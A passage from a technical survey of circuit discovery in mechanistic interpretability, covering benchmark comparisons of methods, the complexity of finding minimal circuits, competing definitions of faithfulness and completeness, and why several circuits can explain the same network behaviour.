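Over all tasks and models in the original benchmark, EAP-IG with varied inputs did best on average. Exact edge patching did worse than its approximations on Qwen, and worse than random scores on the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest this is because it takes so much compute that they had to use fewer prompts, and because it tests each edge separately. Testing edges separately can't be the whole explanation, because learning a mask tests many edges at once and didn't do best either.

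The last method in the table computes EAP-IG scores on repeated resamples of the prompts and discards edges whose scores change sign across resamples. It then selects edges by integer programming, which optimises the whole selection instead of adding edges greedily.

*CircuitKIT*, a software toolkit from July 2026, still recommended EAP-IG as the default. In October, *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) introduced JuntaLearner, which scores sets of components. It repeatedly draws a set, patches all its members together and makes the members of high-scoring sets more likely to be drawn again. The sets start large, to expose joint effects, and shrink during training. The method can also hold some later components at their clean values so that they can't compensate for the patch.

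On MIB's public test data, JuntaLearner had a better CMD than the circuits released with *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), another recent method that learns a ranking. Vaidyanathan and colleagues also found that Matryoshka circuits for the Mary-and-John task scored well above the full model, which improves their CPR. They criticise both MIB summaries for weighting the step from 1% to 2% of the network the same as the step from 50% to 51%, by which point almost any ranking has recovered the behaviour. Their own summary gives small circuits more weight, and by that measure JuntaLearner did better than the attribution methods on average. Which method comes out ahead therefore depends on the scoring as well as the circuits.

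### Why no algorithm can promise the smallest circuit

Researchers doing causal discovery lack information about the system, whereas those looking for a circuit have the network's weights, which determine the output of every subgraph on every prompt. The difficulty is computational. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges and therefore 2³²⁴⁹¹ subgraphs, too many to test one by one.

A problem with many candidates can still be easy if an algorithm can skip most of them. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) studied whether such algorithms can exist for networks made of plain layers of neurons. They defined a range of circuit questions, some about a single input and others about all inputs, and proved many of them intractable. Some of the proofs translate a known hard problem, such as finding a clique of a given size in a graph,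 into a circuit question. A fast algorithm for that circuit question would then also find cliques quickly, which is impossible unless P = NP.

Many of the questions stay intractable even when certain features of the network or circuit are small, and many also have no efficient algorithm with a guaranteed approximation. These are worst-case results, so a heuristic may still work well on a particular trained network, but one cannot assume that a circuit found by ACDC or EAP-IG is close to the smallest possible.

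Adolfi and colleagues also found easier questions. One is how to find a *quasi-minimal* circuit, which reproduces the behaviour and contains at least one component whose removal would break it. If we remove the edges one at a time, in any order, at least one removal must turn a working circuit into a failing one, because the full graph works and the empty graph fails. Binary search finds such a removal in about 15 tests for GPT-2 small. The resulting quasi-minimal circuit may still contain thousands of unnecessary edges.

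### Circuits with provable guarantees

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* extends this idea to four kinds of minimality. Its example is a network with two binary inputs, x₁ and x₂, and six components:

- v₁ = x₂
- v₂ = v₃ = x₁
- v₄ = v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂
- v₆ = 0

The symbol ⊕ means exclusive or, which is 1 when exactly one of its two arguments is 1. The output combines all six components with ⊕. Since any value combined with itself gives 0, the output is always x₂. A circuit works if its components alone give x₂ for every input.

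| Kind of minimality | What breaks the circuit | Example | Tests for 32,491 edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing one particular component | v₁ to v₅ | About 15 |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component | v₁, v₂, v₃ | Up to about 530 million |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components | v₂, v₄ | 32,491, if the criterion is monotonic |
| Cardinally minimal | No smaller circuit works | v₁ | Exponential in the worst case |

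In the locally minimal circuit, v₂ and v₃ cancel each other. Removing either one alone breaks the circuit, but removing both leaves v₁, which works. Testing components one at a time therefore makes the circuit look as small as possible, although it is three times as large as necessary. *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* found a similar problem with the formal criteria proposed in the Mary-and-John study. A circuit can meet all of them and still contain a smaller circuit that also does.

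A criterion is *monotonic* if adding components to a working circuit never stops it from working. With a monotonic criterion, a single greedy pass gives a subset-minimal circuit. The pass tries removing each component in turn and keeps it only if the circuit fails without it. The kept component stays necessary after later removals, because removing it then would leave a subset of a circuit that already failed, and by monotonicity no such subset can work. ACDC makes a similar pass, but it compares each subgraph with the previous one instead of applying a fixed criterion, so this result doesn't directly cover it.

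The usual criteria for language models are not monotonic. In the example above, v₁ works alone but fails once v₂ is added. On MIB's name task for GPT-2 small, the ensemble method's CPR is 2.43, while the full model scores 1. The method's circuits must therefore outperform the full model over a wide range of sizes, and adding the remaining edges brings the score back down.

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* gives a condition that guarantees monotonicity. The circuit must match the model for every input in a continuous region, even when the ablated components are set to any values they take on inputs from a region at least as large. Combining some components' values from one input with the remaining components' values from another must also produce a state that the network could reach by itself. This second requirement resembles the positivity condition in Pearl's known-order theorem, and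 a deterministic network violates it in much the same way. The guarantee therefore applies to an idealised set of activations larger than the set the network actually reaches.

If the criterion is monotonic, we can also find the smallest circuit. If removing a group of components from the full model breaks the behaviour, every working circuit must contain at least one member of that group. A smallest set that includes a member of every such group is therefore a smallest working circuit. Finding one is NP-complete, though modern solvers can often do it in practice. Using only small groups gives a lower bound on the circuit's size, and if a circuit found by greedy search has exactly that size, it is as small as possible.

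The experiments in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* used small image classifiers, with neurons or image filters as components. One version of the greedy pass checked each circuit on sampled images, and the other checked it with a program that proves properties of neural networks. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, only 46.5% of the circuits checked by sampling kept matching the model across all slightly altered versions of the images. All the circuits checked by proof did, but they were larger, averaging 19 filters instead of 16. The proofs took about 50 minutes per circuit, compared with a fraction of a second for sampling. Programs of this kind can't yet handle large language models.

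### Which assumptions of causal discovery carry over

| Assumption | Status in circuit discovery | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No cycles | Holds | The layers supply an order, though merging heads from different layers can create a cycle. |
| No hidden common causes | Holds if the graph includes every component | A researcher can record every activation. |
| Causal Markov condition | Holds, but adds little | Each component is a function of what it reads, and the wiring is already known. |
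| Modularity | Holds | Overwriting an activation changes no weights. |
| The experimenter can set every variable | Holds, and extends to edges | A researcher can change what a single reader receives. |
| Every combination of values can occur | Fails | The prompt determines all activations. Patching creates the missing combinations. |
| Causal faithfulness | Fails, but patching doesn't need it | Methods that score edges separately need a similar assumption: an edge that matters has an effect when patched alone. |
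| No superfluous arrows | Irrelevant | The aim is to drop edges with small effects, even though they exist. |
| Exact knowledge of the probabilities | Irrelevant for one prompt | The output is exact. Sampling error returns when researchers average over prompts. |
| One causal graph behind all the data | Holds for the wiring, uncertain for the circuit | Different prompts may depend on different edges. |

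## Two meanings of faithfulness

Causal discovery and circuit discovery use the word "faithfulness" for different things. Causal faithfulness relates a probability distribution to its true causal graph, while circuit faithfulness relates a circuit to the full model.

| | Causal faithfulness | Circuit faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| What it compares | The independences in the data and those the true graph implies | The circuit's output and the full model's output |
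| Status | An assumption that researchers can only partly test | A measurement |
| Possible values | Holds or fails | A number, with 1 as the ideal in the usual version |
| What it depends on | The system's equations | The circuit, the prompts, the metric and the ablation |

### From explanations to circuits

The second meaning comes from research on explaining language-processing systems. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning behind a model's prediction, and plausible if people find it convincing. They imagine a system that explains a model's answers by highlighting words in the input. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation when the answer is wrong. Users would perform better with this system because they would trust the right answers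 more, but the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model decided.

Researchers can't check an explanation directly against a model's reasoning, because that reasoning is what the explanation is meant to reveal. Jacovi and Goldberg found that researchers relied on assumptions instead. One is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Under this assumption, researchers can test an explanation that makes its own predictions, such as a decision tree, by how often it agrees with the model. This agreement is called fidelity. Other researchers erased the input words that an explanation ranked highest to see whether the model's decision changed.

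Circuit researchers run similar tests on components. Circuit faithfulness measures fidelity, meaning how closely the circuit's outputs match the model's, not whether the circuit computes them in the same way. It is a matter of degree, as Jacovi and Goldberg recommended. They argued that every explanation simplifies and so must be wrong on some inputs, so a yes-or-no standard would reject every method.

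### Three criteria for the Mary-and-John circuit

Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for judging a circuit. One of them, circuit faithfulness, requires F(C), the average logit difference when circuit C runs on its own, to be close to F(G), the value for the full model. Their circuit scored 3.10 against the model's 3.56, a gap of 0.46, so they reported that it achieves 87% of the model's performance.

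A smaller circuit came even closer, with a gap of 0.1. It left out the heads that lower the right name's score and the backup heads, which copy the name only when the usual heads are ablated. The smaller circuit would therefore rank higher on circuit faithfulness alone, even though Wang and colleagues considered it less complete.

Their second criterion, completeness, requires the circuit and the model to stay similar when both lose the same components. For every set K of components in the circuit, the gap

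|F(C without K) − F(G without K)|

should be small. Suppose a model contains two identical subcircuits, and either is enough to produce the answer. A circuit with only the first matches the model perfectly. But if we remove that subcircuit from both, the circuit has nothing left while the model still answers correctly.

A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million such sets, too many to test. Wang and colleagues tried random sets, whole groups of heads with the same function, and sets built by a greedy search to maximize the gap. Their circuit passed the first two tests, and the smaller circuit did not. The greedy search found sets with gaps of up to 3.09 for their circuit, which is 87% of the full model's logit difference, and gaps about as large for the smaller one.

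The third criterion, minimality, is meant to exclude unnecessary components. For each component v, there must be some set K of other components such that removing v after K substantially changes the circuit's performance. This definition allows redundancy. In the example with two identical subcircuits, a circuit containing both is minimal in this sense because each becomes essential once the other is removed, but it is not subset-minimal because either one works alone. In the Mary-and-John circuit, every head met the criterion with a change of at least 1% of the model's logit difference.

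### The normalised score

A widely used version of circuit faithfulness comes from Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*:

(m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

- m is a measure of the behaviour, such as the logit difference, averaged over prompts.
- m(C) is its value when the circuit runs with everything outside it ablated.
- m(G) is its value for the full model.
- m(∅) is its value for the empty circuit, with every component ablated.

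Subtracting m(∅) removes whatever performance remains after a complete ablation. The 87% for the Mary-and-John circuit does not include this correction. A score of 0 means the circuit does no better than the empty one, and 1 means it matches the full model on average. The formula also allows scores below 0 or above 1.

Published faithfulness scores vary widely. Marks and colleagues used a circuit with a score of only 0.21 to describe how a small language model makes verbs agree with their subjects across a relative clause. They had kept the circuit small enough to inspect by hand. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a circuit with a score of 3.48 and one in a different model with a score of 0.07.

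Marks and colleagues also changed the meaning of completeness. They apply the same formula to everything outside the circuit, so a perfect circuit has a completeness of 0. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) follows this usage. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) keeps the older definition, which compares the circuit with the model under any knockout.

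The newer test is a single case of the older one, with K equal to the whole circuit, so it is much easier to run but can miss redundancy. Suppose a model gives the right answer if D and at least one of A and B work, and a researcher proposes the circuit {A, D}. The circuit scores 1 and its complement, B alone, scores 0, so the circuit looks complete. But if we remove A from both the model and the circuit, the model still answers correctly through B and D, while the circuit fails.

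Vaidyanathan and colleagues measure a circuit's necessity with a score called *kill*, which equals 1 minus the complement's score if both use the same ablation. Removing a component that many tasks share harms the target behaviour, but the harm isn't specific to that behaviour. Their *net* score corrects for this by subtracting the average damage to other tasks.

### Why neither kind implies the other

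If the coefficient on X₂ in the cancelling model is increased from 1 to 1.25, then X₃ = −2·X₁ + 1.25·X₂ + noise, while X₂ is still 2·X₁ + noise. Raising X₁ by one unit changes X₃ by −2 along the direct path and by 2 × 1.25 = 2.5 along the path through X₂, for a total effect of 0.5. Causal faithfulness holds because every pair of variables is dependent, whether or not we condition on the third.

Now treat the system as a network with the noise fixed at zero. Let X₁ = 1 be the clean input, X₁ = 0 the corrupted input, and X₃ the output we measure. Then m(G) = 0.5 and m(∅) = 0. A circuit that keeps only the indirect path has m(C) = 2.5, so its score is

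(2.5 − 0) / (0.5 − 0) = 5

or 500%. A circuit that keeps only the direct path scores −2/0.5 = −4. Both circuits are poor substitutes for the model, although causal faithfulness holds.

The score grows as the paths come closer to cancelling. If the indirect path contributed 2.1, keeping it alone would give a score of 21, and at 2.01 the score would be 201. At exactly 2, the score is undefined because the denominator is zero, and causal faithfulness also fails.

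A circuit can also score badly in a system with no cancellation. If the direct path contributes 3 and the indirect path 1, a circuit with only the indirect path scores 0.25 because it leaves out most of the effect. In real networks, even a small omission can reduce the score to zero. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) found that the smallest edge attribution patching circuit with at least 90% of the nodes in the hand-built Mary-and-John circuit scored 0%.

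Conversely, a circuit can score exactly 1 when causal faithfulness fails. Let X affect Y through three intermediate variables, each with its own noise. The paths through M₁, M₂ and M₃ contribute 2, −2 and 1. X and Y are independent given M₃ because the other two paths cancel. Those paths are still open, so the graph does not imply this independence, and causal faithfulness fails. A circuit with only the path through M₃ has the same effect as the full model, so it scores 1.

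| Contributions of the paths | Path in the circuit | Circuit faithfulness | Causal faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 and 2.5 | 2.5 | 5 | Holds |
| −2 and 2.5 | −2 | −4 | Holds |
| −2 and 2 | Either | Undefined | Fails |
| 3 and 1 | 1 | 0.25 | Holds |
| 2, −2 and 1 | 1 | 1 | Fails |

The circuit through M₃ also passes both completeness tests and the minimality test. Those tests never remove M₁ or M₂ separately, because neither belongs to the circuit. Whether omitting M₁ and M₂ matters depends on what the circuit is used for. Together, their paths add nothing to the intact model's output, but someone using the circuit to predict the effect of ablating M₁ would expect no change, when the output would fall by 2.

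Opposing paths also complicate comparisons between discovery methods. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) notes that a method that correctly identifies strong negative components adds them to its circuits early. This lowers the circuits' scores and can make the method look worse on CMD, the MIB summary that penalises any distance from 1.

### How the score depends on the ablation

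Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, identified six choices that researchers make when they test a circuit:

- how finely they divide the model, for example into heads or neurons
- whether they ablate nodes, edges or whole paths from input to output
- what replaces the ablated activation: zero, a mean, noise, or a value from another prompt
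- whether they ablate at every token position or only at some
- whether they corrupt a clean run or restore clean values in a corrupted one
- whether they change the circuit or everything outside it

Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same choices. They then retested the Mary-and-John circuit with different methods. Wang and colleagues had described this circuit as a set of edges but tested it by ablating nodes. Node ablation leaves every connection between two heads of the circuit intact, including connections that are not in the circuit. When Miller and colleagues instead ablated the edges outside the circuit, keeping the original distinction between token positions, the median score rose from near the published 87% to well over 100%.

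Other changes had smaller but consistent effects. Scores were lower when ablations used activations from other prompts instead of mean activations, and when they were applied at every token position. The score rose with the number of prompts used to calculate the means, and was higher when the repeated name came first in the sentence than when it came second. Scores for two other published circuits were similarly sensitive. Miller and colleagues point out that scores far from 100% would have given the original researchers less confidence in their circuit, and might have led them to choose different edges.

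Some of this sensitivity arises because different ablations test different claims. Miller and colleagues show this with one of the tiny transformers on which ACDC, the edge-pruning algorithm, had done poorly. At each position in a string, the network outputs the proportion of characters so far that are x's. One of its edges carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every input. Replacing that edge's activation with one from another input therefore changes nothing, but replacing it with zero destroys information the network needs.

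The earlier evaluation replaced activations with zeros to decide which edges belonged to the correct circuit, but replaced them with activations from other inputs to search for those edges. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind of ablation for both, and applied it to edges throughout, ACDC and two other algorithms recovered the circuit perfectly. For the Mary-and-John task, they recommend using zeros if the circuit should include whatever makes the model produce a name, and mean activations if it should only explain which name the model produces. The best circuit for a set of prompts is defined only relative to a choice of ablation and metric.

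### Scores on single prompts

An average score near 100% can hide large differences between prompts. For the Mary-and-John circuit, Miller and colleagues found single prompts with scores in the tens of thousands of percent. The result therefore depends on whether one averages before or after dividing. Suppose m(∅) is zero, the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Dividing the averages gives 4/4.1, or 98%. Averaging the two ratios, 75% and 1,000%, gives 538%. Wang and colleagues divided the averages; averaging the ratios gives their circuit a substantially higher score.

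Wu and Barez (2025), in *Query Circuits*, looked for circuits behind a language model's answers to individual exam questions, and circuit faithfulness, the usual score, often went above 1 or below 0. They measured performance as the probability of the correct option minus the average probability of the other three. On one marketing question, the full model scored 0.17 on the original version and 0.39 on the corrupted one, so removing the clue had helped it. The circuit scored 0.09, worse than the model on either version, but its circuit faithfulness was still 1.32 because the numerator and denominator were both negative.

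They propose a bounded alternative:

1 − |m(G) − m(C)| / |m(G) − m(∅)|

with any negative result replaced by 0. This penalises overshooting and undershooting equally, and gives the circuit for the marketing question 0.68. In the example with path contributions of −2 and 2.5, it gives 0 to both one-path circuits. The bound removes extreme values, but it also hides how extreme they were, and the score is still undefined when the paths cancel exactly.

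Another option is the KL divergence between the model's and the circuit's output distributions, which Bayat Makou and colleagues use. It has no denominator that can approach zero, and it doesn't depend on which answer is correct. The second property fits Jacovi and Goldberg's advice that tests of an explanation should apply equally to a model's mistakes. But a divergence of 0.3 is hard to interpret by itself, so Bayat Makou and colleagues also compare each circuit with 100 random sets of edges of the same size. Wu and colleagues report numerical problems with KL divergence in their experiments.

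Wu and colleagues tested whether the extreme scores arise because a circuit chosen for its average performance suits some prompts better than others. They searched for a separate circuit for each prompt, but the scores still varied widely. For one prompt in a subject–verb agreement task, the score was within 0.27 of 1 for a circuit of 31 edges, but its distance from 1 reached about 80 at some other circuit sizes.

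The largest distances usually occurred on prompts where the full model's own effect, the denominator, was close to zero. The absolute gap between circuit and model, however, tended to be smaller on those prompts. Wu and colleagues' explanation is that when a prompt produces a stronger effect, most of the increase comes from the important edges, while the minor ones contribute about as much as before. Omitting the minor edges therefore causes a larger relative error when the whole effect is weak.

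They conclude that the variation is largely harmless. Miller and colleagues were more worried, because overshoots and undershoots can offset each other and give a circuit a good average. The ratio alone is not enough to determine which view is right for a given circuit. A score of 5 may come from a weak effect that the circuit misses by a tiny amount, or from two strong paths that nearly cancel, as in the worked example, where the circuit's output is off by 2. Reporting m(C), m(G) and m(∅) separately would distinguish these cases. Wu and colleagues found small absolute gaps, which suggests that an omitted strong path was not the usual cause of such scores in their tasks.

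### Interventional and counterfactual faithfulness

Some researchers add an adjective to "faithfulness" to show what kind of test a circuit has passed. *Observational* faithfulness requires only that the circuit and the model give the same outputs over a chosen range of inputs. *Interventional* faithfulness requires that they respond alike when a researcher makes the same change inside both, and that the model's behaviour stays the same when the change is outside the circuit. The original completeness criterion tests whether the circuit and the model respond alike to the same internal change, but only when that change is an ablation.

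Tests of *counterfactual* faithfulness treat the whole circuit as a single component. Denoising it tests whether it is sufficient for the behaviour, and noising it tests whether it is necessary. The same two tests on everything outside the circuit show whether the rest of the network can produce or disrupt the behaviour.

Faithfulness can also describe a hypothesis about the algorithm a network runs. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, write such a hypothesis as a small causal model and match its variables to parts of the network's activations. They then give one variable the value it would have on another input, make the corresponding change in the network, and check whether the causal model's output agrees with the network's. They measure faithfulness as the share of cases in which the outputs agree.

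They trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers and tested several hypotheses at each layer. A causal model that computes the whole sum in one step agreed perfectly with the network at every layer but gives no information about the order of the additions. A model that first adds the first two numbers was only partly accurate in the middle layers. The full computation graph also gets a perfect score as a circuit and is similarly uninformative.

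## When several circuits explain the same behaviour

Several circuits may reproduce the same behaviour equally well while leaving out different components. The circuit is then not identifiable from their scores, and scoring them on more prompts of the same kind won't help. Researchers still usually write about "the" circuit for a task, as if there were only one.

### What an equivalence class depends on

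A circuit equivalence class contains all circuits that a chosen set of tests cannot tell apart. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a way to specify those tests. (The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon while showing it photographs of people. They found "active" brain regions because they had not corrected for the number of tests.) The paper treats an explanation as a simplified model that answers questions about the network, and defines the task by three choices:

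- **Queries:** the questions that the explanation has to answer, with a weight for each. One query might be what the network outputs on a certain prompt, and another what it outputs when a researcher sets a certain head to a certain value.
- **Admissible explanations:** the candidates, such as all subgraphs of the computation graph.
- **Error measure:** how far a candidate's answer is from the network's.

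The total error of a candidate e is its average error over the queries:

L(e) = sum over queries q of weight(q) × error of e on q

The task is identifiable if exactly one candidate has the lowest total error. If several tie, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all of them instead of picking one arbitrarily. If the lowest error is zero, the tied circuits all match the network's answer to every query, so the tests can't distinguish them. Circuits tied at a higher error may make mistakes on different queries, in which case their answers to individual queries would distinguish them.

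### Two copies of the same input

The paper's worked example is a network with one input X, which is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0. Two components copy it, so A = X and B = X, and the output is Y = A OR B. The network therefore always outputs X, and either copy alone would be enough to produce that output.

The four candidate circuits are the empty one, {A}, {B} and {A, B}. Components outside a circuit have the value 0. When a researcher intervenes on a component in the circuit, the circuit's output is computed with the same intervention. Intervening on a component outside the circuit doesn't change the circuit's output. The table gives the share of inputs on which each circuit's output is wrong.

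| Query | Network's output | Empty | {A} | {B} | {A, B} |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | X | p | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Set A to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 − p | 0 |
| Set A to 0 | X | p | p | 0 | 0 |
| Set B to 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 − p | 0 | 0 |
| Set B to 0 | X | p | 0 | p | 0 |

Ordinary circuit faithfulness uses only the first row, where three circuits are perfectly faithful. Preferring the smallest circuit rules out {A, B} but leaves {A} and {B} tied. Any other preference that depends only on the network's structure must also rank {A} and {B} equally, because swapping the labels A and B turns {A} into {B} without changing the network.

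Only {A, B} matches the network in all the other rows. When a researcher sets A to 1, the network outputs 1 whatever X is, but circuit {B} still outputs X, which is wrong when X is 0. Setting B to 1 rules out {A} in the same way. If p is ½ and all five queries have equal weight, the total errors are 0.7 for the empty circuit, 0.2 for {A}, 0.2 for {B} and 0 for {A, B}.

Setting A or B alone to 0 never changes the network's output. But applying the same two ablations to the circuits as well, as in Wang and colleagues' completeness criterion, rules out {A} and {B}. With A set to 0, circuit {A} outputs 0, while the network still outputs X.

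With a third copy C, and Y = A or B or C, ablating one component at a time is no longer enough to tell the circuits apart. Circuit {A, B} gives the same output when either member is ablated, as does the full network, so these ablations don't distinguish it from {A, C}, {B, C} or the full network. Setting C to 1 distinguishes {A, B} from the full network, because it changes the network's output from 0 to 1 but doesn't change the output of {A, B}. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes the general point that giving a component the value it has on another input distinguishes more explanations than ablating it.

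Several circuits can agree with a network even under every intervention on a single component. Suppose the network has four copies of a component, and its output Y is 1 when at least two of them are 1. A circuit with any three of the copies passes every such test. If all the copies are 1, setting two of the circuit's copies to 0 at once reveals the difference, because the network still has two copies at 1 and the circuit has only one. Similarly, in causal discovery, experiments on a few variables at a time cannot distinguish certain causal graphs.

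In these examples we know where the copies are. In a large network, redundant paths may be active only on some prompts, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls it an open problem to find the interventions that separate them.

### Why more queries can only shrink the class

Let Z(Q) be the set of circuits that give the network's exact answer to every query in a set Q. Let Q′ contain all the queries in Q and some others.

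1. Take any circuit in Z(Q′). It answers every query in Q′ exactly.
2. Every query in Q is also in Q′, so the circuit answers every query in Q exactly.
3. The circuit therefore belongs to Z(Q), and Z(Q′) is contained in Z(Q).

The weights don't matter as long as they are positive, because an average of errors is zero only if every error is zero. Widening the set of admissible circuits can add members to the class but cannot remove any.

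The result is about exact answers. If the candidates include the full computation graph, at least one of them is exact on every query. But a researcher who considers only small circuits may find that all of them have errors, and then a new query can create a tie. Suppose circuit 1 has an error of 0.1 on the first query and 0.2 on the second, while circuit 2 has 0.2 and 0.1. Circuit 1 is the unique best on the first query, but the two circuits tie with an average error of 0.15 over both.

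Adding queries can also rule out every small circuit. The full computation graph gives the correct result for every query, so it always stays in the class, and in the example with two copies it is the only circuit left. Leaving a component out of a circuit implies that intervening on it has no effect. If the queries include interventions on every component, an exact circuit must therefore contain every component that has any effect, which in a transformer is nearly all of them. Researchers can keep the circuit small by tolerating some error, but several small circuits may then fall within the tolerance.

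### Comparison with Markov equivalence

Markov equivalence classes shrink in the same way, because experiments can split them but can't merge them. The two kinds of class differ in most other respects.

| | Markov equivalence class | Circuit equivalence class |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Rival hypotheses about one unknown causal graph | Subgraphs of one known computation graph |
| What the members share | Which variables are adjacent | The direction of every edge they have in common |
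| Where they differ | The direction of some edges | Which edges and components they contain |
| Number of edges | The same for every member | Can vary |
| What defines the class | Conditional independences | The chosen queries, candidates and error measure |
| Criterion that uses only the graphs | The Verma–Pearl theorem | Impossible in general |

At most one graph in a Markov equivalence class is the true causal graph. By contrast, A and B both exist in the network and both carry the input to the output, so {A} and {B} each correctly describe part of the wiring. It would be false, however, to claim that the output depends on A alone.

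The last row of the table comes from changing the example to Y = A *and* B. The network still outputs X and its computation graph is the same, but a circuit with only one copy now always outputs 0, so {A, B} is the only perfect circuit even without interventions. The same computation graph can therefore have a class of three circuits or a class of one, depending on what its components compute. The Verma–Pearl theorem doesn't depend on the functions, because it compares the independences that two graphs imply for any choice of functions.

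A criterion for circuits would therefore have to use the components' functions as well as the graph, and no general one is known. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* has the closest result, which gives necessary and sufficient conditions for two *networks* to share an interpretation. It defines two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Its test for this equivalence produces variants of each network by altering components outside the circuit, then checks whether the internal representations of one network's variants are more similar to each other than to those of the other network's variants.

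On the Mary-and-John task, this measure of agreement averaged 0.13 between GPT-2 models and models from the Pythia family, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. Earlier researchers had found different circuits in the two families by hand, so the result is plausible. But the method requires knowing which components lie outside the circuit, so it can't help a researcher choose between rival circuits in one network.

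### Counting every circuit in a small network

Nobody can list all the circuits in a language model that pass a test, so Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, used networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example, trained to compute exclusive or (XOR), has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output.

They searched for explanations in two ways. The first starts with circuits. They ran every subgraph with all other neurons and connections removed, and found 85 perfect circuits, meaning ones that gave the right answer on all validation data. For each circuit, they then looked for ways to read its neurons as logic gates so that every neuron's activation was consistent with its gate and with the gates that feed into it. The circuits had 45,543 consistent readings in total, an average of 535.8 each.

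One neuron can have several readings because its activation can take many values, while a logic gate has only two, so the reading depends on which activations we count as "true". In another XOR network, one neuron's activation is highest when both inputs are 0, lower when one input is 1, and lowest when both are 1. With a cutoff of about 0, the neuron computes "not both". With a cutoff of 0.32, it computes "neither". Each choice requires different gates later in the network. That network had 59 perfect circuits but 114,230 readings.

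The second search starts with an algorithm and looks for a part of the network that implements it. Méloux and colleagues wrote down two ways to build XOR from simpler gates and tried to match each intermediate gate to a group of neurons. They tested each match as Pîslar and colleagues did, by swapping in values from another input. They found 159 matches that agreed in every case, including some for each algorithm. So neither the algorithm nor its location was unique, even though the test used interventions.

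When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. No network had exactly one circuit with exactly one interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one match for an algorithm.

Training a network on more tasks had the opposite effect. Méloux and colleagues trained networks with three neurons per hidden layer to compute between one and six logic gates at once. The number of explanations fell significantly as the number of gates rose to four, but did not change significantly after that. They had expected a fall because a network with more to compute has less spare capacity for each task. Language models perform a huge number of tasks, so these counts may not extend to them.

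The last experiment used a larger network, trained to tell handwritten 0s from 1s in the MNIST image collection. Its layers have 784, 128, 128, 3, 3, 3 and 1 units. Méloux and colleagues could enumerate circuits only in the small final part, from the first layer of three units onwards, and found 3,209 that worked. Combining any of these with all of the earlier layers gives a working circuit for the whole network, so the whole network has at least 3,209. This shows that a larger network can have many working circuits because a small part of it does. It doesn't show how many circuits the wide layers contain, or whether a network without such a narrow final part would also have many working circuits.

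Some of the counts are too low because, in the experiments that varied the size and the number of tasks, the search covered only circuits that leave out more than 30% of the network and never assigned one gate to several neurons. But the main test for circuits was lenient. It required the right answer, not the same numerical output as the full network, and it included no interventions on the circuit. A stricter set of queries might leave far fewer candidates. Adding a useless edge to a circuit also makes it count as a different circuit. All the networks in the study are small stacks of plain layers, not transformers.

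### Stricter tests on a similar network

The forum post series "Which Circuit is it?" tried such a set of queries on an XOR network with two hidden layers of two neurons each. Circuits with the same neurons can have different edges, so the posts describe each circuit's neurons and edges separately.

*How Far Can Observation Take Us?* reports that several sets of neurons computed XOR perfectly, many of which were not subsets of one another. Counting edges did not single out one circuit either, because two circuits with the same neurons and number of edges could both be perfect. The post then compared the circuits' numerical outputs with the full network's, first with noise added to the inputs and then with inputs far outside the training range, such as (0, 10) instead of (0, 1). Two sets of neurons, numbered 34 and 44, still performed too similarly to tell apart.

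The post also reports the same tests on a network trained with almost no noise. The circuits differed more in this network, but which one was better depended on the test. Set 44 was more robust to noise, while set 47 did better on the distant inputs. No circuit matched the full network on all these queries, so adding queries changed the ranking of the circuits without narrowing a class of equivalent circuits.

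Interventions on single neurons in the first network slightly favoured set 34 over set 44. *Comparing Across Possible Worlds* then applied the tests of counterfactual faithfulness. Several circuits got perfect scores for sufficiency and necessity. The tests on everything outside the circuit were more informative, and only set 34 had the best score on both. Likewise, in the example of two copies, {A} looks perfect until we notice that B can also produce the behaviour.

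But all the edge variants of set 34 got the same scores, including some where neither contained the other. The post suggests that tests on activations may have reached their limit, and that telling the variants apart may require looking at the weights.

A simpler explanation is that the tests did not intervene on individual edges. Swapping the activations of whole neurons in the full network is the same experiment for every circuit with those neurons, whichever edges it contains. Patching a single edge could separate the variants, because a circuit without that edge implies no change, whereas the network's output changes at least slightly if the edge has any influence. But if we required exact agreement, edge patching would favour the variant that keeps every edge. The evidence also comes from one tiny network for each training method, so it is unclear how often the neuron-level tests would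 find a single best set of neurons.

### Sampling noise is a separate problem

A discovery method may return different circuits on different runs even if only one circuit is best. It estimates the importance of each edge from a limited number of prompts, and a small estimation error can move an edge above or below the threshold. More prompts reduce this sampling noise, but they don't break the tie between {A} and {B}, because we already know the errors of both exactly.

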